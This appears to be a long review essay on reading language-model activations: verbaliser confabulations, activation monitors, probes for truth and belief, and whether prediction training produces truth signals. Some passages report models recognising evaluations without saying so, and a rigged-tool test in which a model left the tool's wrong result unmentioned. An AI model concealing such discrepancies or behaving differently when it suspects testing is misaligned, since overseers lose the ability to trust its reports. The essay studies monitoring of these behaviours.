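The same descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model has just read. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description claimed that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage did not name. Another description, for the couplet, quoted a line of verse that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these errors confabulations. (Farquhar and colleagues used the same word for wrong answers that vary between samples, whereas here the mistake belongs to the reading tool.)

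To see when such errors occur, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

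These checks work only for claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the text, and not for claims about what the model is computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one claim of the second kind, that a model recognises when it is being tested, by looking for changes in the expected direction. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and flagged the answer if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Pushing the activations towards a representation of being tested raised the share of flagged answers, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

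This supports using the method to compare situations, but the rates mean little on their own. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own writing did, partly because the 50 sampled tokens could easily miss the passage where the model wrote about it. But even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage gave no sign of an evaluation.

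Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in. The training examples need known answers, which usually come from the original prompt. Direct questions are convenient, but they can suggest their own answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with an invented story about memorable brand names. A verbaliser receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

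### Keeping the input and representing its truth

A reading tool can recover only what the vector contains, and in one sense the vector contains everything in the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely get different last-token vectors, so they call the map from prompts to vectors injective. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors, for example by making an attention head pick out the first token where the prompts differ. The two vectors can therefore coincide only for exceptional weights.

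Different prompts also produced distinct vectors in practice. Among 100,000 prompts, the smallest distance between two vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, both far above the 0.000001 threshold that Nikolaou and colleagues set for a collision. Their recovery algorithm, which needs the vectors at all positions, took 28 seconds on average to reconstruct a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 Small. They left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone, which is closer to the verbaliser's task. All language models are invertible in the sense that different inputs give different vectors, but *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inversion in practice.

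None of this shows that a model represents truth. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" different vectors, although it has learned nothing about Australia. A well-trained verbaliser might even learn to describe the two prompts from those vectors, but its descriptions would not be evidence that the network encodes any facts about Australia.

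Even if a model's vectors keep every relevant detail, they may not arrange the details in a way that separates true statements from false ones. Suppose a vector has one number for the country, 1 for France and −1 for Italy, and one for the city, 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome:

| Statement | Country | City | Country × city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is in Italy | −1 | −1 | 1 |
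| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rome is in France | 1 | −1 | −1 |

All four vectors are different, so the code loses no information. But the true statements lie at opposite corners of a square and the false ones at the other two, so no straight line separates them and a linear probe must fail. If a layer multiplied the two numbers and added the result to the stream, the probe would work perfectly. The multiplication combines the city and the country in a way that matches the facts, without adding information about the prompt.

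Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That is right for properties that the text alone determines, but not for truth, which also depends on the world. Even if a vector perfectly preserves the sentence "The coin I tossed yesterday landed heads", no probe could use it to determine whether the coin landed heads.

### When a reading mentions an error

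The descriptions sometimes refer to a problem that the model does not mention. In a test before the release of Opus 4.6, a user posed an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked the model to run it through a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions for the token where it gave the answer referred to deception and to awareness that something was incorrect, but those for earlier tokens did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

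They checked part of this account with a second method, which traces how much individual features contribute to an output. This confirmed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before the tool ran and relied on it more than on the tool's result. That explains where 491 came from, but it doesn't confirm that the model registered an error. It is also unclear what the "incorrectness" refers to, since 491 is the right answer to the problem but misreports what the tool returned.

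The verbaliser's own knowledge makes such mentions harder to interpret. The verbaliser starts as a copy of a capable language model, so if it can recover "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from an activation, it can also work out that the sentence is false. A linear probe has no such knowledge to add. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that a verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't encode. They expect this to be a smaller problem than if someone asked the model a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives one activation and not the whole conversation. That is reasonable for long conversations, but one activation may well be enough to recover the whole text of a six-word sentence.

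Anthropic now puts more weight on reading activations, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the company's Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but it now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey argues that improving and evaluating these monitors becomes more urgent as models' written reasoning reveals less of their thinking.

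## What it would mean for a model to represent truth

Before looking for truth in a model's activations, researchers have to decide what would count as finding it. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also plausible, common in ordinary text and something most people believe. A probe that separates it from "Rome is the capital of France" could be responding to any of these properties. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this problem is hard to avoid because researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to train and test a probe, and among such claims truth nearly always coincides with another property, such as being easy to verify online.

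### Five properties that a truth signal might track

A signal that looks like truth might track whether a sentence is true of the world. It might instead track how common or plausible the sentence is, whether it is true within the current text or story, how confident the model is in its verdict when asked if the sentence is true, or whether the speaker intends to be honest. The table compares the first four of these properties on five test sentences.

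| Sentence | Factual status | Plausibility | Truth in the Holmes stories | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | High | True | High |
| Paris is not the capital of France | False | Low | False | High |
| Bats are blind | False | High | Probably false | Varies between models |
| Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective | False or neither | High | True | Depends on how the model takes the question |
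| The Milky Way contains an even number of stars | True or false, but nobody knows which | Middling | Unsettled | Low |

The plain fact and its negation differ in factual status, plausibility and truth in a story, so a probe trained only on such pairs could learn any of the three. They do not differ in confidence, because a well-informed model is as confident that the negation is false as that the fact is true. The sentence about bats separates factual status from plausibility, and the sentence about Holmes separates it from truth in a story.

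A sentence can also be plausible but rare, such as "Paris is not the capital of Peru." *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) builds difference-of-means directions between sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. An earlier estimate suggests that the four kinds of sentence occur about equally often in ordinary text, so these directions probably don't just reflect frequency. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies two more properties that can coincide with truth in a probe's training data: agreement with a persona's beliefs and compliance with instructions.

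A sentence can be true within a text without being true of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* entry, "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is not true as a claim about detectives in our world, but it counts as true in answer to a quiz question about who Holmes was. One proposal is to read it as short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective", which is true of our world. Similarly, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that when a prompt contains a false passage, following it is acceptable if the aim is to be faithful to the context, but not if the aim is to be factually correct.

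Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, designed a way to separate whether a statement is true from whether a character believes it. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but a model playing Charles Darwin should endorse it. They compare such statements with false statements Darwin would have rejected on the same topics. Since both groups are false, any consistent difference between their probe scores must come from something other than whether the statements are true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

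The table leaves out honesty because it depends on who says a sentence and why. People can sincerely say something false, or say something true while trying to lie. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) study the difference between honesty and truth using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies believing it. They therefore describe a speaker, Robin, by separately specifying the state of the world, her evidence, her belief, and whether she is asserting a sentence or only reading it aloud.

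Twelve models judged whether sentences like Moore's made sense when Robin said them. They accepted these sentences more often when she was reading the first half from a worksheet, by 40 percentage points without written reasoning and 53 with it. Acceptance of an ordinary coherent sentence rose by only 15 and 6 points, respectively. The judgements therefore depended on the speech act as well as the wording, although the models may have been applying a rule they had learned about the puzzle. Some named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

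A model's answer can also conflict with a probe without being a lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorts such conflicts into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, which means that the probe does better on some inputs and the answers do better on others. In many cases the probe did better only because it was better calibrated on uncertain questions. Confidence may also be more than one signal. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe finds for accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind a model's stated confidence.

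### True statements and correct answers

Some experiments give a model sentences written by people and test whether its activations reveal which are true. Others test whether its activations reveal which of its own answers to questions are right. Success in one kind of experiment does not guarantee success in the other.

Suppose a model internally tags every statement as true or false, and its tags are right 90% of the time. On a list of statements, half of them true, a probe that reads the tags perfectly will also be right 90% of the time. Now suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions by following its tags. It gets 10% of them wrong, but it has tagged every answer it gives as true. The probe therefore gives all the answers the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the tags came in degrees and tended to be weaker for wrong answers, the probe could detect some errors, but it would then be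 measuring the model's confidence.

Answers also differ from statements in that an answer such as "yes" is neither true nor false without its question. If a model's vague answers are usually wrong and its specific ones usually right, a probe can score well by detecting vagueness rather than whether the answer fits the question. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by balancing the training labels so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the target.

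### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation of truth should meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to different degrees. They leave open whether any model has a representation that does well on all four, and think attributing beliefs to models would be much less helpful if none does.

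Accuracy means that the readout matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is much harder to establish what a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. Probes that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 met the accuracy standard on simple positive statements, scoring over 80% on common facts. But their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", even after some training on other negated sentences.

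Coherence is about how a probe's readings fit together. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it should assign between 0.7 and 0.8 to the two sentences joined by "and". Rewording a sentence should leave the reading unchanged. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so the probabilities assigned to those two claims should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to give consistent readings for a sentence and its negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probe's readings were not robust when they reworded negated sentences.

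Coherence alone can't identify truth, because truth in a completely specified imaginary world would also satisfy it perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as another property that would satisfy coherence. It would do so only roughly, because if 60% of people believe each of two claims, as few as 20% may believe both.

Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark published probes in 2023 that are a good example, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines them. Marks and Tegmark trained the probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes were right 97% of the time in two Llama-2 models, while a classifier given only the wording was right 49% of the time.

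*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clear failure of probes to transfer between datasets, though for answers rather than statements. Probes trained on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies a question, a passage and an answer. Training on HaluEval itself gave 0.99, and the directions learned from the two datasets had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08. The lowest scores mean that the TruthfulQA direction often ranked wrong answers above right ones, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a different readout.

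The last standard, use, requires that the representation help determine what the model writes. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello meets this standard in how it represents the state of the board. Researchers could read from its activations that square e4 held a black piece, and when they changed the activations to indicate a white piece, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The image-counting transformers described earlier fail this standard at some final-layer positions, where the count was readable but no longer affected the answer.

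It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses one of a board position, because it is less clear how a change of belief should affect the output. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use with practical questions. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends holding a newspaper overhead, that would be evidence that it uses the representation.

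### A proposition and an attitude towards it

A representation that marks a statement as true is only part of a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that explaining a model requires finding its propositional attitudes, each of which combines a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", with an attitude towards it, such as believing, wanting or supposing. Finding the concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition is not enough either, because the model might treat it as a goal, a belief or a temporary assumption.

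The sentence codes discussed earlier probably preserve a proposition without any attitude towards it. A truth probe may detect an attitude, but the researcher supplies the proposition by choosing the sentence. The probe also can't show by itself which attitude it has found. If someone tells a model to suppose that Paris is in Italy, the model might represent the sentence as true only for the sake of argument.

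Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. According to the information principle, a state represents something if the two correlate under the relevant conditions, such as those during training. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what the state does, in particular whether it drives behaviour directed at the thing. Probes provide evidence about information, while interventions like the one on the Othello model provide evidence about use. Many philosophers now think a complete theory needs both principles.

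Chalmers proposes thought logging, a running record of a system's important attitudes, as a long-term aim. An entry for a chess program might record that it judges, with 80% confidence, that moving its queen to f8 will win. Standard probes are far from this, because they test propositions that researchers have chosen in advance and need known facts for training. Feng and colleagues came somewhat closer in 2024 with probes that first identify people and countries and then match them, which lets the probes recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy."

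None of this requires a model to have a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a target of 70. Chalmers suggests calling such states "generalized" attitudes where the word "belief" would be contentious.

There is also a way to test for beliefs without looking inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, can predict how a model responds to many different questions about the same case. For a yes-or-no decision they assume

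log-odds(yes | z) = a + b × log-odds(z)

The constants a and b depend on the question, not the case. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, a decision or a bet. They inferred z from some of the responses and predicted the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

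This weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 argument that a model's behaviour offers too little evidence to reveal stable beliefs. But z measures how consistently a model acts as if something were true, and a consistently wrong model could be just as predictable. z also doesn't show where in the activations the belief is, or whether it has a single representation.

### Whether two values are enough

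A model may call a claim true under one wording and false under another. Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief either way. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb offers a more exact account, in which a rational belief is one with a stably high probability. Roughly, an agent believes B only if

P(B | E) > ½ for every possible piece of evidence E that is compatible with B

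In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.999, which seems high enough for belief. But if the agent learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability falls to 0.5, so the agent's initial confidence was not a stable belief. Requiring stability prevents an agent from believing that each ticket will lose while knowing that one must win. Staffel (2016) questions whether stability is enough to explain rational belief. Similarly, a high probe score on one prompt doesn't show whether the score would stay high after the model processes more text.

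In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) take inspiration from Leitgeb. They retrain a probe after relabelling some statements as true, then count how many of its judgements change. The model's activations stay the same, so this measures how much the probe depends on the researchers' labels. A closer test of Leitgeb's idea would add evidence to the prompt and read the activations again.

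Some sentences may also be neither true nor false. Gottlob Frege, who introduced truth values into logic, recognised only two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Truth Values*), but he allowed that a sentence might have neither. Glanzberg (2004) lists him with P. F. Strawson among those who at some point accepted this possibility. The sentence about Holmes may be one such sentence if the name "Sherlock Holmes" refers to nobody.

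Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define "neither" by what the model knows. For a statement φ and the model's internal knowledge K:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold ζ.
- φ is false if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities fall short.

Under this definition, the sentence about the number of stars is "neither" for any model that has not learned the answer, even though the sentence is in fact either true or false. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it could be "neither" for a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau. Labels based on human knowledge can therefore fail to match what the model has learned, and a probe trained on them may learn the researchers' distinctions rather than the model's.

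Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a single axis from false to true can't represent this third category, but this doesn't follow from the definition alone. If both thresholds are 0.8 and the model gives φ a probability of 0.5, φ is "neither" and belongs in the middle of the axis. A single number can't show why a sentence falls there, though. The model might have balanced evidence or none at all, or the probe might be inaccurate.

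Dies and colleagues distinguish two further cases and report that models represent them differently. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses invented names that the model should never have encountered, whereas "Gotham City is in New Jersey" comes from fiction that it probably knows well.

### Three strengths of claim

Experiments on truth can support three claims of different kinds:

- The information is recoverable. A probe can predict factual status from activations, including on sentences where wording and plausibility don't give the answer away.
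- It is recoverable in one form across subjects. The same probe works without retraining on cities, arithmetic and medicine, and on negated and combined sentences.
- The model acts on it. Changing the representation changes what the model writes in the way that a change of belief should.

The first claim requires accuracy, the second adds coherence and uniformity, and the third requires the model to use the representation. A model could use separate truth signals for geography and arithmetic without having a common one. It could also have a common signal that its later layers don't use, so evidence for either the second or third claim doesn't establish the other.

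## Whether learning to predict text should produce a representation of truth

A language model first learns by predicting text that nobody has labelled as true or false. If its activations nevertheless separate true statements from false ones, learning to predict must have produced the distinction. One possible reason is that false claims tend to occur together in what people write. For example, someone who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat.

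Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this pattern the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. An argument from the pattern to a representation of truth needs four premises:

1. True statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones.
2. The model has memorised enough facts to register when a statement conflicts with them.
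3. Registering the conflict improves its predictions of later text, beyond what topic and style already provide.
4. Training finds this improvement and stores the result in a form that a simple probe can read.

The last premise relies on the theories described earlier, which connect hidden factors in text to directions in activation space. The other premises depend on what real text is like, and the evidence for them is uneven.

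To check whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators judged every mention of an event. Among the mentions with a certain verdict, 2.1% were labeled "certain-false". If that label were distributed at random, two such mentions from the same article would both have it 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice that. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation counts as false even though the sentence may be true. The result may therefore show only that denials cluster.

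### A small world with one fact per subject

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test whether clustering could produce a truth signal. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One example might be "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the full list of attributes.

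Suppose that half the examples are true and that there are 512 attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.5 every time. An outcome with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits of prediction error, so this model pays about 1 bit on a true example and 10 bits on a false one. A model that checks the first pair against its memory pays almost 0 bits and 9 bits. Checking saves about one bit on average. With many attributes, the saving approaches

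H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. If falsehoods are rare, training has little to gain from detecting them.

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a single layer. Its attention averages evenly over the tokens so far, after multiplying each one's vector by a learned matrix W. A normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length. After training, W has roughly this effect on a subject x and an attribute y:

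W eₓ = −α₁ eₓ + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

Here e is a token's input vector, u is its output vector, g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. All four coefficients are positive. For "France's capital", the layer subtracts the subject and adds "Paris". For "Paris", it adds "France's capital" and subtracts "Paris". When the two tokens appear together, these terms cancel. If the text has "Rome" instead, all four terms remain in the sum. If every coefficient is 1, the sum has length 0 for "Paris" and length 2 for "Rome".

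Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. The vector also contains a fixed part that marks the token's position. If this part has length 1 and we ignore everything else in the vector, the total length is 1 after "Paris" and √5 after "Rome". Normalisation therefore leaves the fixed part at 1 after "Paris" but shrinks it to 0.45 after "Rome". A probe that reads this one number can tell true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe could do so at this position.

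The network also uses the difference when it predicts the second subject's attribute. After a false pair, the same division shrinks that prediction, which makes the probabilities flatter. The first subject's correct attribute also remains in the vector, where it ties with the second subject's. After a true pair, the cancellation removes the first subject's attribute.

### Memorising first, separating later

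In a larger experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust the embeddings and the attention as well. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even in false examples. A linear probe began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network learned to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair.

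So for thousands of batches, the network had learned the facts but had no readable truth signal. A network can learn that the capital is Paris without learning to mark "The capital is Rome" as false, because training has to reward the second ability separately.

The signal took longer to appear when false examples were rarer. It still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true, but when all of them were, it appeared only in the simplest network. That network's fixed attention always mixed the first pair into later vectors, so the signal emerged as a by-product of memorising. When training could adjust the attention and all the text was true, the network learned to attend only to the current token and lost the information about the first pair.

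The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, with two to nine layers, on English sentences from CounterFact, a set of simple factual claims. They again paired sentences so that both were true or both were false. By the end of training, a probe could separate true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But each model saw only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment supports a truth signal within a single relation and leaves open whether that signal carries over to others.

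Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, with prompts about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means direction from false to true at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. These results fit the hypothesis, but every sentence concerned languages, so the model may have inferred only that this particular text assigns people the wrong languages. False sentences about geography would have made a better test. The researchers don't claim that Llama uses the mechanism they found in the small network.

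A larger difference from real text is that the artificial data contain no clues from topic or style. Ravfogel and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes the task harder, but it also means that only truth can help the network. In real text, a model could learn that moon-hoax claims and flat-Earth claims tend to appear together without representing either as false. The small network shows that prediction can produce a truth signal when no easier clue exists. It is unknown how much a truth signal would improve prediction once a model has used the easier clues.

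### Learning what kind of author is writing

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give these other clues a central role. They note that text comes from many sources, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars. No source is right about everything, but sources that are usually accurate may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and so form a group, or "persona". A model that recognises the group can use what it has learned about one member to predict text from another, even on a different subject.

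They tested this idea with artificial arithmetic. Four agents wrote equations using operators with two possible meanings, so that "3 op 2" might equal 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. The researchers picked one meaning of each operator at random and called it true. In one dataset, agents A and B usually used the true meanings, and C and D usually used the false ones. In another, each agent was accurate on a different set of operators. The researchers trained a small transformer on each dataset, then trained probes to predict whether the transformer would complete an equation truthfully. They tested the probes on operators the probes had not been trained on. The probes did better with the first dataset, where the same two agents were usually accurate on every operator.

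However, the two groups in this dataset are symmetric, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the equations much the same. The transformer can learn that A and B belong together, but only the researchers' labels make them the truthful pair. Ravfogel's data don't have this symmetry, because the correct attribute is always the same while the wrong ones vary.

Joshi and colleagues also gave Alpaca, an early assistant model, further training on true or false answers from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. They then tested it on 164 other questions, whose answers did not follow from anything in the training examples, and on a separate set of misconceptions. The table gives the share of truthful answers:

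| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |

The trivia result makes it unlikely that practice at answering questions explains the improvement. Something more general must connect one misconception with another, but it need not be truth. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have learned to be sceptical. On the separate set, true answers raised the score by only five points, within the margin of error of about ten, whereas false answers clearly lowered it.

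Joshi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, above chance. Alpaca hadn't answered yet, so the probe can't have been detecting the model's judgment of that answer. The researchers suggest it picked up on the question's style or false assumptions.

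A related view is that a model's answer works like a vote. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes this view in a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Evans suspects that a model answering without written reasoning usually combines many human answers from its training data, giving more weight to relevant ones and to sources that resemble those its developers rewarded for accuracy, rather than evaluating the evidence. Such a model can affirm Fermat's Last Theorem without having checked the proof, as many people can.

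Combining many writers' answers can be much more accurate than copying one. If each writer independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 writers is right about 98% of the time. But the gain disappears if the writers share a mistake, and Evans expects models to do worse where nearly all human answers are poor. Evans also says it is inaccurate to describe models as taking a vote among writers, because they can solve new elementary maths problems without written reasoning.

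### Whether text determines what is true

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that training on text leaves truth out. The central result, Theorem 4.6, covers even a corpus without a single false sentence. In slightly simplified notation:

ŷ = argmax f̂(x | C, P) and V₀(xᵢ) = 1 for every xᵢ in C do not together imply V₀(ŷ) = 1

C is the corpus, P is the prompt, f̂ is the distribution the model has learned, and ŷ is its most probable output. V₀ gives a sentence the value 1 if it is true in the actual world.

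Suppose a model's training corpus contains only true sentences and never mentions Australia's capital. The model might generalise from countries whose largest city is the capital and write "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Every sentence in the corpus could be true both in a world where Sydney is the capital and in a world where it isn't. The model would have the same corpus and prompt in both worlds, so it would write the same sentence. That sentence would be true in only one of them, and nothing guarantees that it is true in the actual world.

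The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract. The introduction says that the learned distributions "can be" statistically independent of what makes sentences true, while the abstract says that a model cannot condition on truth. The stronger claim requires showing that the facts make no difference to the corpus, but the proof simply holds the corpus fixed while the facts vary. If the Australian government sat in Sydney, most writers would say so. Suppose that 95% of writers name the right city, whichever it is. A model trained on thousands of their texts would then produce the right city in either case, so its output would depend heavily on the fact.

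A fact can influence the model only through the corpus. The same is true of a historian who works only from documents, and historians can still learn what happened. The model cannot learn a fact if the corpus is independent of it, but that happens only when no writer had any access to the fact, as with whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

Bouyamourn concedes that the result doesn't mean models always hallucinate, and notes in a footnote that encyclopedia writers have already encoded information about the world as text. One proposed remedy uses an online encyclopedia as evidence and discards any output that does not paraphrase it. The theorem is about what a model writes, so a model with no guarantee of writing the truth could still have activations that separate most true statements from false ones.

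### Whether a model has anything that could be true

Truth belongs to propositions, and Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that language models have none. Mácha distinguishes the truth source problem, that the training data don't reliably mark what is true, from the truth representation problem, that a model couldn't represent truth even if the data did mark it reliably. On this view, current models represent the meanings of tokens, not propositions, and a token such as "Paris" is neither true nor false.

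The conclusion depends on Mácha's demanding definition of a proposition as a discrete unit that has a truth value or a probability, can be changed without affecting other propositions, and is linked to a checkable fact or a good substitute for one. Models do badly on the requirement that changing one proposition leave others unaffected. Mácha cites an experiment in which De Cao and colleagues corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia, which made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

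This shows that models store facts in an entangled way, but a truth signal doesn't require facts to be stored separately. A probe only needs the vectors of true and false sentences to lie in different regions. Mácha accepts that models represent simple propositions as patterns spread over many vectors, and that researchers have found directions associated with factuality. The remaining disagreement is over whether such patterns count as "propositions", which matters for editing models reliably but doesn't affect what a probe can find.

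Mácha also rejects Chalmers's suggestion that predicting the next word as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs. The most probable words can be false, as when people repeat a myth more often than they correct it. That is a good reason not to trust a model's most likely continuation, but it doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish true from false, because a good predictor has to match each context. It should continue a conspiracy forum's post with the myth and a neuroscience textbook with the correction, so it needs both. In Ravfogel's data, a network that ignores whether the first pair was correct cannot reach the lowest possible error, which is a direct counterexample to the claim that the best prediction never requires tracking truth.

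### Meaning supplied by readers

A different objection places truth outside the model altogether. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions. On one route, the person consults human writing and interprets it. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. In both cases, a human reader turns the words into a claim about the world. They count the model's route as sound for a question h if

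P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

that is, if every proposition a reader takes from the model's output is also among those that reliable human sources support. When someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes although it omits water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. By this standard, an output can pass and still be false, if the human sources share the mistake.

Their philosophical argument concerns disquotation, the step from the sentence "Snow is white" to the claim that snow is white. A person can take this step and check the claim by looking at snow. A model, they argue, only ever handles the quoted sentence, so it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital.

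Floridi and colleagues' framework can't settle whether activations separate true statements from false ones, because it deliberately leaves out the model's statistical workings. When they do discuss those workings, they grant that patterns in human writing reflect the structure of the world. They add that even if a model's internal states track features of the world, the tracking depends on the people who wrote the text. A truth probe can work on this information even if the model doesn't understand it.

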